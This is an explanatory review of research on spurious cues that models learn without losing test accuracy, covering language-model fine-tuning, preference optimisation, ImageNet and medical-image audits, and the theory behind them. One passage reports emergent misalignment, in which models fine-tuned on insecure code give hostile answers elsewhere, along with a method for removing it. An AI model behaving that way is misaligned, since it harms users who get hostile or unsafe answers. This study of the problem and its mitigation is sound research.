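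One experiment fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, such as the country of a city or the genre of a book. Each type of fact had its own template with deliberately neutral wording, such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The models were then tested with the template's words changed or with the template of a different type of fact. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-trained versions.

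| Model size | Original wording | Template from another domain | Antonyms, original template | Random words, original template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 93 | 42 | 90 | 24 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 90 | 22 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 93 | 13 |

Changing the template reduced accuracy by 51 percentage points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest. All three therefore depended on the template, and this dependence did not fall steadily with size. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference.

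The last column weakens the claim that the models learned grammar specifically. Random words in the right grammatical pattern produced a correct answer at most 24 per cent of the time, so the question about Paris was not typical. Shaib and colleagues propose that a model relying on a syntactic template should do well on both antonyms and random words. These models did well only on antonyms, which suggests that they used a mixture of grammatical pattern and familiar wording.

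It is also unclear how spurious the templates were. A sentence stating only that Paris has an "association" with something does not indicate whether the answer should be a country or a continent. If the training data contained both facts about the same place, the template might be the only way to tell which answer was correct, and a model would be right to use it.

The researchers measured ordinary accuracy but did not establish that the template left it unchanged. The models scored 92 to 94 per cent with the original wording, but the main comparison did not include a model trained on the same facts with the templates mixed between domains. The template may well have raised ordinary accuracy.

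#### Tests of finished models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models whose training they did not control. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks written with fixed templates. For each input, they treated a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as coming from another domain if not. They then replaced words in both kinds of template with synonyms. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85 per cent with familiar templates to 48 per cent with the others, and GPT-4o's fell from 69 to 36 per cent. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 per cent with both.

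These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly. A template that works well will usually still work when a few words change, whether or not the model associates its grammar with a subject. OLMo-2-7B was also the only one of these models known to have trained on the task data, and Shaib and colleagues describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative. The experiment shows that these models were sensitive to wording, but not that they had learned to link grammar with subject. Again, the experiment did not compare ordinary accuracy with and without the cue.

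### Post-training with weak and strong cues

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports some experiments in which accuracy stayed almost constant. The experiments concerned post-training, the stage at which developers teach a general language model to follow instructions and give good answers. In one experiment, the model answered questions about a passage. In either 10 or 90 per cent of the training examples, the preferred answer contained a date and the rejected answer did not.

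The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO is a related method that uses answers marked as good or bad. The researchers trained 162 models, one for each combination of the three methods, nine kinds of cue, three sizes of Llama model and two cue frequencies. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the three model sizes, at cue frequencies of 10 and 90 per cent.

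| Task and cue | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic; correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic; correct answers are all from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a passage; correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a passage; preferred answers are all "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

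The added words and dates changed average accuracy by no more than 2.4 percentage points. The researchers measured only whether answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the models ignored these cues or learned them without making more mistakes. To find out, they could have counted how often the models added unnecessary dates, or compared the log-odds of the same answer with and without a date. The study also included no models trained without a cue. Its test examples covered a wider range than the training set, so its figures are not strictly ordinary test accuracy.

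Most of the training examples taught the model to decline to answer, so it declined when it should have answered. This explains the large drop for "no answer" more simply than a hidden association does.

In Shuieh and colleagues' arithmetic results, supervised fine-tuning was less accurate than the other methods at both cue frequencies, but its accuracy rose when the cue became more common. These results do not support their conclusion that supervised fine-tuning is more susceptible to shortcuts in arithmetic. The lower scores may reflect how well each method teaches arithmetic, regardless of the cue. Two of the three instruction-following tasks are uninformative because most of the models scored close to zero at both frequencies.

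### Learning the wrong preference

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed why DPO might give weight to an irrelevant cue. In their simplified model, a response has core features that determine its quality and spurious features, such as length or formatting, that do not. For each training pair, let Δc be the preferred response's core value minus the rejected response's, and let Δs be the same difference for the cue. The model's margin, which measures how strongly training has moved it towards the preferred response, is

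m = β(w_c Δc + w_s Δs),

where w_c and w_s are the weights that training adds, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. DPO reduces the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

For small margins, the best weights have an exact formula. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average values of Δc and Δs, scale both differences so that their mean squares are 1, and let r be the average of Δc × Δs. With one core feature and one cue, the formula becomes

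w_s = (2/β) × (μ_s − rμ_c) / (1 − r²).

The cue can therefore gain weight in two ways. If preferred responses contain more of the cue on average, μ_s is not zero, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. If the cue is correlated with the core feature, r is not zero, and some of the weight that would otherwise go to the core feature goes to the cue. The table gives examples with μ_c = 0.5, r = 0.8 and β = 2.

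| Average cue difference, μ_s | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.39 | −1.11 |

In the last row, the cue gets a large weight even though preferred responses do not contain more of it on average. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) similarly notes that its method of balancing writing style between preferred and rejected answers cancels the mean bias but does not remove the leakage.

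Moya and colleagues prove that the cue's weight is "generically" not zero when there is mean bias or correlation, and that more data of the same kind does not remove it. The middle row is an exception because the cue differs between the responses exactly as much as the core feature predicts (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so it adds no information and gets no weight. This exception could easily occur, since it arises whenever the core feature alone determines people's preferences and the cue's expected difference is proportional to the core feature's. The theorem therefore does not show that every correlated cue gains weight when data are unlimited, so the experiments matter more for that claim.

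#### The hotel experiment

In their main language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels for a traveller, based on descriptions of each. The better choice depended on price, distance to a convention centre, star rating and amenities. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The researchers then tested the model with the same correlation, with no correlation and with the correlation reversed.

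They compared this model with others whose training set was 30 per cent ties, which are pairs of equally good hotels with one chosen at random as the winner. Informative ties had large differences in the irrelevant features, and uninformative ties had small ones.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
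| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The researchers did measure ordinary accuracy here, and it was essentially unchanged. Two models that both scored 92 per cent on the ordinary test differed by 23 percentage points when the correlation was reversed. The ordinary test could not have shown which model relied more on street numbers and lobby sizes.

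Some of the drop in accuracy without the correlation may be unrelated to the cues. The model trained with informative ties did slightly better when the cues pointed to the wrong hotel (87 per cent) than when they were uncorrelated with value (83 per cent), the opposite of what would happen if it relied on them. The tests may have differed in difficulty, so comparing models on the same test is more reliable.

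The models with ties also had more training data, but the extra data probably does not explain the whole improvement, because both kinds of tie added the same amount. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy at about 25 per cent when the correlations were reversed. This accuracy reached about 70 per cent with a training set of 32,000 examples, a quarter of which were ties.

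#### Why ties reduce the weight on a cue

Two equally good hotels have the same value for the core feature, so any margin between them comes from the irrelevant features. Suppose the model scores one of them higher by a margin of 2. The DPO loss is 0.13 if that hotel is randomly labelled the winner and 2.13 if it is labelled the loser, an average of 1.13. With a margin of 0, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore reduces the margin, which it can do only by reducing the weight on the irrelevant features. It doesn't directly change the weight on the core feature, because that feature is the same in both hotels.

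A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the ties with the largest margins, and reduced reliance on spurious cues about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. They created their ties by changing the spurious features of a response in a known way, which works only for cues already identified. Ties collected for general variety could also reduce reliance on unsuspected cues, if the responses happen to differ in them. But someone still has to judge that the two responses are equally good, and the cue may influence that judgement too.

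### Finding the factor in the weight changes

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) tried to find a spurious factor without knowing in advance what it was. They studied cases in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour outside that task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the model learns the malicious character of the training examples along with the coding task. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, did not have this effect.

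The malicious character is present in every training example, whereas the corner square in the digit experiments accompanied one label. The character is still irrelevant to the task, and a test of coding alone would not reveal it.

The method begins with an ordinary fine-tuning run that uses LoRA, a technique that adds a small, simple change to each of the model's weight matrices. The researchers then calculate each change's top singular vectors. These are the input direction that the change amplifies most and the output direction that it produces in response. Under three assumptions, this pair of directions represents the spurious factor:

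- The spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, although the size of the push can vary.
- The task is varied, so its effects are spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of vulnerability.
- The push from the spurious factor is much larger than the push from the task, because the pretrained model did not expect the two to occur together.

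If s is the average size of the spurious push, t is the size of the average task push and k is the number of directions over which the task is spread, the overlap between the recovered and true directions is at least

1 − 2t/(s√k),

minus an error that shrinks as the data set grows. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. If t is a fifth of s and k is 16, the guaranteed overlap is 0.9. If t equals s and k is 4, the guarantee is 0, so the largest direction could represent something else.

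Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then discard the first fine-tuned model and train again from the pretrained one. At each step, they remove the part of the update that lies along the identified directions. The model keeps what it learned along those directions in pretraining, but fine-tuning can add little to it. The table compares this method, called GRASP, with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary → GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
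|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% → 0.5% misaligned answers | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 0.47 → 0.40 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

The task score for insecure code is the share of completions that contain a vulnerability, because the models were trained to write vulnerable code. It fell by 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. Measured task performance therefore stayed nearly the same in the first two experiments, while behaviour on unrelated questions changed. In the third, the model fine-tuned with GRASP gave better financial advice than the one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but both did worse than the pretrained model, which scored 1.69.

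These results are good evidence that the identified directions account for much of the unwanted behaviour. On insecure code, blocking them worked better than blocking a direction found with labelled examples. However, the main comparisons do not include blocking a random direction or the second-largest one, which would show how much the results depend on choosing the top direction.

The researchers also chose data sets in which their assumptions were plausible. Their method narrows the search, but they recommend that investigators inspect the largest direction and judge whether it represents a spurious factor. The method is least suited to rare cues, such as a mark on three training images, which would probably account for too little of the total weight change to appear as the largest direction.

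## Audits of models trained on real data

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers had planted the cue or already knew about it. An auditor instead takes a model trained on ordinary data and has to find out which cues it learned. Audits can therefore reveal cues that nobody would have thought to plant, in models and data that people use.

An auditor usually has no control network. Yang and colleagues could train a second network without the marked images and attribute differences in output or accuracy to the marks. An auditor with a single network can show that its outputs respond to a cue, but not how accurate it would have been if trained without that cue. The ordinary test set doesn't help much, because it usually contains the same cues as the training set.

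### Cues in ImageNet

Two audits from 2022 searched ImageNet for such cues. Both are now historical, since much more capable models have replaced the networks they tested.

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, started with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small changes designed to make it fail. People can often recognise what the units of such a network respond to. For each class, Singla and Feizi ranked the units just below the last layer by

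importance = average activity on pictures assigned to the class × weight from the unit to the class,

and kept the top five. Five online workers then examined each unit. They saw the pictures that activated it most, maps of the regions responsible, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more strongly. If most of them thought that the unit responded to a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled it spurious. Otherwise, if most chose the main object, they labelled it core.

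The audit covered 1,160 units in 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The workers judged 160 units (14 per cent) to be spurious, and 93 classes (40 per cent) had at least one. Singla and Feizi chose the 232 classes from those on which several models did best or worst, so the share for the whole of ImageNet could be higher or lower than 40 per cent. Examining only five units per class also misses some cues, and spurious units were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five units were spurious.

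To test whether ordinary networks used these cues, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the regions that the units highlighted. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 per cent of unaltered pictures of drakes (male ducks). Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise was added to a spurious region, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it was added to a core region, such as the bird's head.

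The figure of 95.4 per cent corresponds to 62 out of 65 pictures, which came from the training data rather than a test set. Singla and Feizi chose the 65 that activated each unit most. The experiment therefore shows that water can determine the answer when it is prominent, but not how often it does so in a typical picture of a drake. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two, although they tested core and spurious regions on different sets of pictures.

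### Pictures that contain only the cue

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues that could produce a class label even when the object was absent. A feeder was visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15 per cent. With around 1,300 pictures per class, the first 15 per cent is roughly 200 pictures, far more than the ten that were sometimes enough to create a link between a cue and a class in the NICO++ experiment.

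They began by splitting the network's score for each class into a sum,

score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …,

where each α is the contribution of one direction in which the internal activity varies among training pictures of that class. For hummingbirds, one of these directions corresponded to feeders. To see what a direction represented, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to make that direction's contribution as large as possible. If the result mainly showed something other than the class object, and the training pictures with the largest contributions agreed, a researcher marked the direction as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

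Neuhaus and colleagues then built Spurious ImageNet, a data set of real photographs that contain a cue without its class, such as feeders without hummingbirds. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They measured a network's reliance on a cue by AUC, the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability on a randomly chosen test picture of the class than on a randomly chosen cue-only photograph. An AUC of 1 means that the picture of the class always gets the higher probability, while 0.8 means that the cue-only photograph gets it in about one comparison in five.

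The researchers included only photographs that fooled at least two of four networks, which makes the problem look more common than it is. However, they also collected 30 pictures of feeders, canals or buildings, and American flags without using a network to select them. Their adversarially trained network labelled 21 of these "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", so selection does not explain the whole effect, at least for this rather inaccurate network.

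Neuhaus and colleagues also tried to remove the cues without retraining. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts each spurious direction's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and average AUC before and after SpuFix.

| Network | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
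| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on about 21,000 classes | 87.0% → 87.0% | 0.910 → 0.913 |
| EVA-G, pretrained on a larger collection | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

In the last four networks, reliance on the cues fell while accuracy stayed the same to one decimal place, as one would expect from hidden associations. Neuhaus and colleagues make the same point about feeders. The network wrongly labels as "hummingbird" pictures of a kind that the test set hardly contains, so test accuracy cannot reveal the mistake.

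But SpuFix removed only a small part of the cues' influence on these networks, so the unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence about the effect of the rest. It removed much more from the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Several of the new errors involved classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", whose objects often fall outside the cropped test picture. The network had been using the surroundings to classify these pictures correctly, so those cues did raise its test accuracy.

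Pretraining on a dataset with about 21,000 classes improved ConvNeXt-L's AUC far more than SpuFix did. One likely reason is that this larger dataset has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so a network has to learn to distinguish a flag from a flagpole.

#### Later audits of image classifiers

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) used a method that can detect influences too weak to change a model's answer. They removed one of an image's 196 square patches at a time and recorded how far the vision transformer's probability for the correct class fell. They then divided the largest fall from a patch outside the box around the object by the largest fall from a patch inside it. For example, if the largest fall is 0.15 outside the box and 0.10 inside it, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above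 1 suggests reliance on a spurious cue.

In this audit, networks with the same architecture could differ substantially in how much they relied on spurious cues, depending on how they had been trained. In some ImageNet classes, several networks relied heavily on watermarks or backgrounds. The method is less suited to a cue that fills many patches, such as grass, because removing one patch leaves the others. It also measures something different from the two older audits, so its results can't be used to update their counts of affected classes.

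*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports a similar variation between a vision transformer and a ResNet, even though their accuracy was close. The researchers used an image generator to alter features of the test pictures. Both models responded to irrelevant features, but the transformer responded more to broad, low-level cues and the ResNet to finer details.

### Cues that people cannot see

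The ImageNet audits depended on people recognising a cue in a picture. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may fail for cues that have no specific location in the image. Cameras and image-processing software leave many such traces. JPEG compression, for example, discards some detail to save space, and the amount depends on the quality setting.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders, networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on these numbers, could often identify how the picture had been processed. For encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, probes could exceed 80 per cent accuracy in identifying which of six JPEG settings had been used, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

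Camera settings are harder to test, because photographers choose them to suit the subject. A probe might predict a long lens just because the picture shows a bird. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95 per cent of each picture. Probes still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time for every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 per cent for some. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

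They then tested whether these traces affected recognition, using a simple classifier that labelled each test picture according to the most similar pictures in a reference collection. For a photograph of a dog with a certain JPEG setting, for example, the classifier did better if the dogs in the collection had the same setting and everything else had a different one. It did worse if the dogs had the different setting. When the researchers assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when every picture had the same setting. A trace that strongly influences similarity can therefore have little effect on accuracy unless it correlates with the labels.

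A test with real cameras gave similar results. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of a pair to search for the other. Some encoders almost always found the match when the rest of the collection came from a different type of camera than the query. When the rest came from the same type as the query, a near-perfect score could fall below 85 per cent.

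These experiments show that encoders retain the traces and that the traces can interfere with recognition, but not that an encoder linked a particular trace with a particular subject during training.

#### Why encoders retain the traces

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They found that pictures of different subjects do tend to have different camera settings. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, football photographs had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They then deliberately created stronger correlations, planting a cue that an audit had already found.

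They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the training pictures. With probability p, a picture received its class's setting, and otherwise it received a random one. About 45 classes shared each setting, so the cue could narrow down the answer but not replace the content of the picture. Suppose a picture has the setting assigned to class A but not to class B. By Bayes' rule, the setting alone multiplies the odds of A against B by

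(p + (1 − p)/22) ÷ ((1 − p)/22).

This is 3.4 when p is 10 per cent and 89 when p is 80 per cent, so even a weak correlation can lead a network to learn the setting.

As p increased, probes read the JPEG setting more accurately from the trained ResNet-50, and the setting interfered more with recognition. The network also became more sensitive to traces the researchers had not manipulated, such as resizing and camera make. On the original test pictures, strong correlations noticeably reduced accuracy, but weak ones did not. On test pictures recompressed the same way as the training set, accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation.

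The second test corresponds to ordinary test accuracy because its pictures share the training set's correlation. A developer who split the recompressed pictures at random would have seen the network improve. With a weak correlation, the same network would also have passed a test on the original pictures, so neither result would have revealed the cue.

Probes accurately predicted the settings from the early layers of every ResNet-50 examined. In deeper layers, the settings became harder to predict in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but easier to predict in the one trained with a strong correlation. Ordinary training can thus discard much of a trace present in the early layers, and a useful correlation prevents this.

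#### The cost of removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues also tried to reduce sensitivity to image-processing traces in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. One method blurred pictures and altered their colours during training. The other, applied after training, added a layer that made JPEG settings hard to detect. The table gives accuracy in per cent and three measures of interference. Each measure is the difference, in percentage points, between a case where the trace helps and one where it hurts.

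| Method | Accuracy | JPEG | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training pictures | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The interference was small to begin with, and removing most of it lowered accuracy by up to 1.7 points. The traces may have been helping the network, or the methods may have also destroyed useful detail. In larger pretrained models, the added layer reduced sensitivity while maintaining or slightly improving accuracy, which is better evidence that the traces were not needed.

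Altering the training pictures also raised accuracy on a set of sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this gain to weaker reliance on the traces. However, removing some of the colour from the training pictures might by itself improve accuracy on sketches.

### Medical images

Medical data contain many cues that can help a model on an ordinary test, because illnesses, patient characteristics and hospital procedures tend to occur together. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined programs that predict a tumour's genetic and molecular properties from microscope images. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*.

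In tumours, a mutation in the BRAF gene often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a form of genetic instability. A program might therefore predict the mutation by recognising signs of MSI. Suppose 100 of 200 tumours have the mutation, and MSI is present in 80 of those and in 20 of the others. A program that recognises only MSI classifies 160 of the 200 correctly, or 80 per cent. But it gives the same answer for all 100 tumours with MSI, so it cannot distinguish the 80 that have the mutation from the 20 that don't.

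Researchers tested the programs within groups of similar patients, such as those whose tumours all had microsatellite instability or those with high-grade breast cancer, and performance fell substantially. For some predictions, the programs' overall accuracy was just over 80 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

This is good evidence that the correlated features contributed to the headline accuracy, but part of the fall may have occurred because tumours within one group are harder to tell apart. Whether the cue counts as spurious also depends on the program's purpose. MSI is a real property of the tumour, but a program that only detects it adds nothing for a doctor who already knows the patient's MSI status.

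Schilling, Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, tested networks on labels that an X-ray should not reveal. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays and trained networks to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the networks had used differences such as the model and location of the X-ray machine. They could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another.

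Training a network to predict a label such as beer consumption from knee images is a useful way to audit a data set, because accuracy above chance shows that the images contain cues related to the patients. Some of these cues may not come from the equipment, since age or body weight might also be visible in a knee and correlate with diet. The result also does not show that a network trained to detect arthritis would use the same cues, because that network would have a core feature to learn, while the one predicting beer consumption had little except cues.

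### Which audits can identify a hidden association

An audit can find a cue that determines many of a network's correct answers without showing whether the network could be as accurate without it. In the hotel experiment of Moya and colleagues, an auditor who examined only the model trained on ordinary pairs might have concluded that street numbers and lobby sizes were raising its accuracy. Only the comparison with a second model showed that a model could be just as accurate while relying less on them. The same could be true of the water behind the drakes, since a network trained on drakes against varied backgrounds might recognise them just as well.

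Audits that start from a model's errors have the opposite limitation, because they miss cues that never changed the model's answers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a benchmark built from questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. The researchers kept the errors they could trace to spurious cues, and found 124 types. For each type, the benchmark has one realistic question from an existing data set and ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364 questions. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1 per cent correctly, which shows that such cues still caused errors in large models in mid-2025.

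The table separates the audits by what they establish about accuracy.

| Audit | Effect of the cue on accuracy | Can it identify a hidden association? |
|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet | Helps on selected training pictures | No, because it has no comparable network without the cue |
| Spurious ImageNet | Little or none in most networks when SpuFix weakens the cue, but some cues help | Partly, because SpuFix removes only some of the influence |
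| Patch removal (Kang and colleagues) | Not measured | No, although it detects changes in probability |
| JPEG settings correlated with classes (Stojnić and colleagues) | Raises it when the test set shares the correlation; no noticeable loss on original pictures if the correlation is weak | Yes, because the researchers also trained a network without the correlation |
| Tumour images | Raises it | No, because the cue contributes to the headline figure |
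| Knee X-rays and diet | Provides most or all of the accuracy above chance | No, because there is little or no core feature |
| SpuriVerse | Lowers it on selected questions | No, because the benchmark includes only cues that caused errors |

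## Theory of why training keeps a cue it does not need

A network often learns a spurious cue even when it could classify every training example from the core feature alone. This is largely because of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A cue that correlates with the label helps reduce the error from the first step, whether or not the network will need it later.

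### Two features and one error

Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the core feature equal y, and let the cue equal a·y, where a is the size of the cue relative to the core feature. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_c × core + w_s × cue = (w_c + a·w_s) y.

Training reduces the squared difference between the score and the label. The difference is zero whenever w_c + a·w_s = 1, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data perfectly. One of them, (1, 0), gives the cue zero weight.

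Suppose both weights start at zero, and let r = 1 − w_c − a·w_s be the error that remains. A step of size η adds ηr to the core weight and ηra to the cue weight. The cue weight is therefore always a times the core weight, and training stops at

(w_c, w_s) = (1, a) / (1 + a²).

The core feature then contributes 1/(1 + a²) to the score and the cue contributes a²/(1 + a²). The table gives the scores in favour of the correct label, so a negative score is a misclassification.

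| Size of cue, a | Core contribution | Cue contribution | Congruent score | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.8 |

With a = 0.5, the model has a hidden association. It classifies even conflict examples correctly, and its squared error on ordinary test data is zero, as it is for a model with no cue weight. With a = 3, the same procedure produces a shortcut, so in this model hidden associations and shortcuts differ only in the size of the cue.

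The two features compete because the same error updates both of their weights. Once the features together predict the label, both weights stop changing. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a psychological model of learning, has the same form.

The starting weights also matter. If a = 0.5 and the model starts with a core weight of 0.9, only 0.1 of the error is left to divide between the features. After training, the cue contributes 0.02 and the conflict score is 0.96. A network that learned to use the core feature during pretraining may therefore learn less of the cue than one trained from scratch.

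### Rare exceptions and the statistical skew

If the cue has the wrong sign in one example in a hundred and a = 0.5, a perfect fit requires both w_c + 0.5w_s = 1 and w_c − 0.5w_s = 1, which is possible only if w_s = 0. Gradient descent eventually removes the cue, but slowly. With training time measured as the number of steps multiplied by a small step size, the cue contributes 0.19 at time 5 (almost as much as it would without exceptions), 0.09 at time 100, and 0.004 at time 500. The model classifies every example correctly throughout, including the exceptions.

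The delay arises because the congruent examples soon have almost no error, so only the exceptions, which make up 1 per cent of the data, push the cue weight down. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call this imbalance a statistical skew. They analyse linear classifiers with classification losses such as the exponential loss, e^(−y × score). This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing.

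In their simplest task, the core feature equals y and the cue has size 1. Let p be the share of congruent examples and t the training time. Solving the equations for gradient descent from zero weights gives

w_c = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_s = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

The table shows the result when p = 0.99.

| Training time | Core weight | Cue weight | Cue weight ÷ core weight |
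|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 0.19 |

The cue weight rises towards ½ ln 99, or about 2.3, and never falls. The cue becomes less important only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth is only logarithmic in time. The classifier never makes a mistake on either kind of example, so the association is hidden, and practically no amount of training would remove it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the ratio of cue weight to core weight shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that is zero when p = 0.5 and increases with p.

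They also tested the idea on neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a congruent cue and one with a conflicting cue, and then duplicated the congruent copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new kinds of example, so the set is no harder to fit perfectly. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue, both on MNIST digits and on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 set had only 5,000 distinct images, which kept overall accuracy low.

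Qiu and colleagues found that networks with unlimited data kept a strongly correlated cue after learning the core feature, which fits the statistical skew. Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear networks, which is harder to reconcile with it. The difference may arise because both features in their task were noisy. No weights could then classify every example correctly, so the loss has a single minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent can reach it in a reasonable time whatever the size of the cue.

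### Hard examples and the geometric skew

Training for longer does not always remove the cue, even with unlimited time. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, long training with the exponential or logistic loss generally brings it close to the max-margin classifier. Up to a scaling factor, this is the classifier with the smallest weights among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Using the cue can make it possible to reach those scores with smaller weights, so training can keep the cue.

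Suppose the congruent examples include a blurred digit with a core value of 0.2, while the few conflict examples are all clear, with a core value of 1. The cue is +1 or −1. Without the cue, the blurred digit requires a core weight of 5, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. With the cue, the conditions are

0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 for the blurred congruent digit, and

w_c − w_s ≥ 1 for the clear conflict digits.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67. Their squares sum to 3.2, compared with 25 for the classifier that ignores the cue.

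The max-margin classifier classifies all the training examples correctly, but it misclassifies a blurred digit with a conflicting cue, giving it a score of 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33. If one test image in a hundred is blurred and, independently, one in a hundred has a conflicting cue, only one in 10,000 has both, so the mistake would hardly affect ordinary test accuracy.

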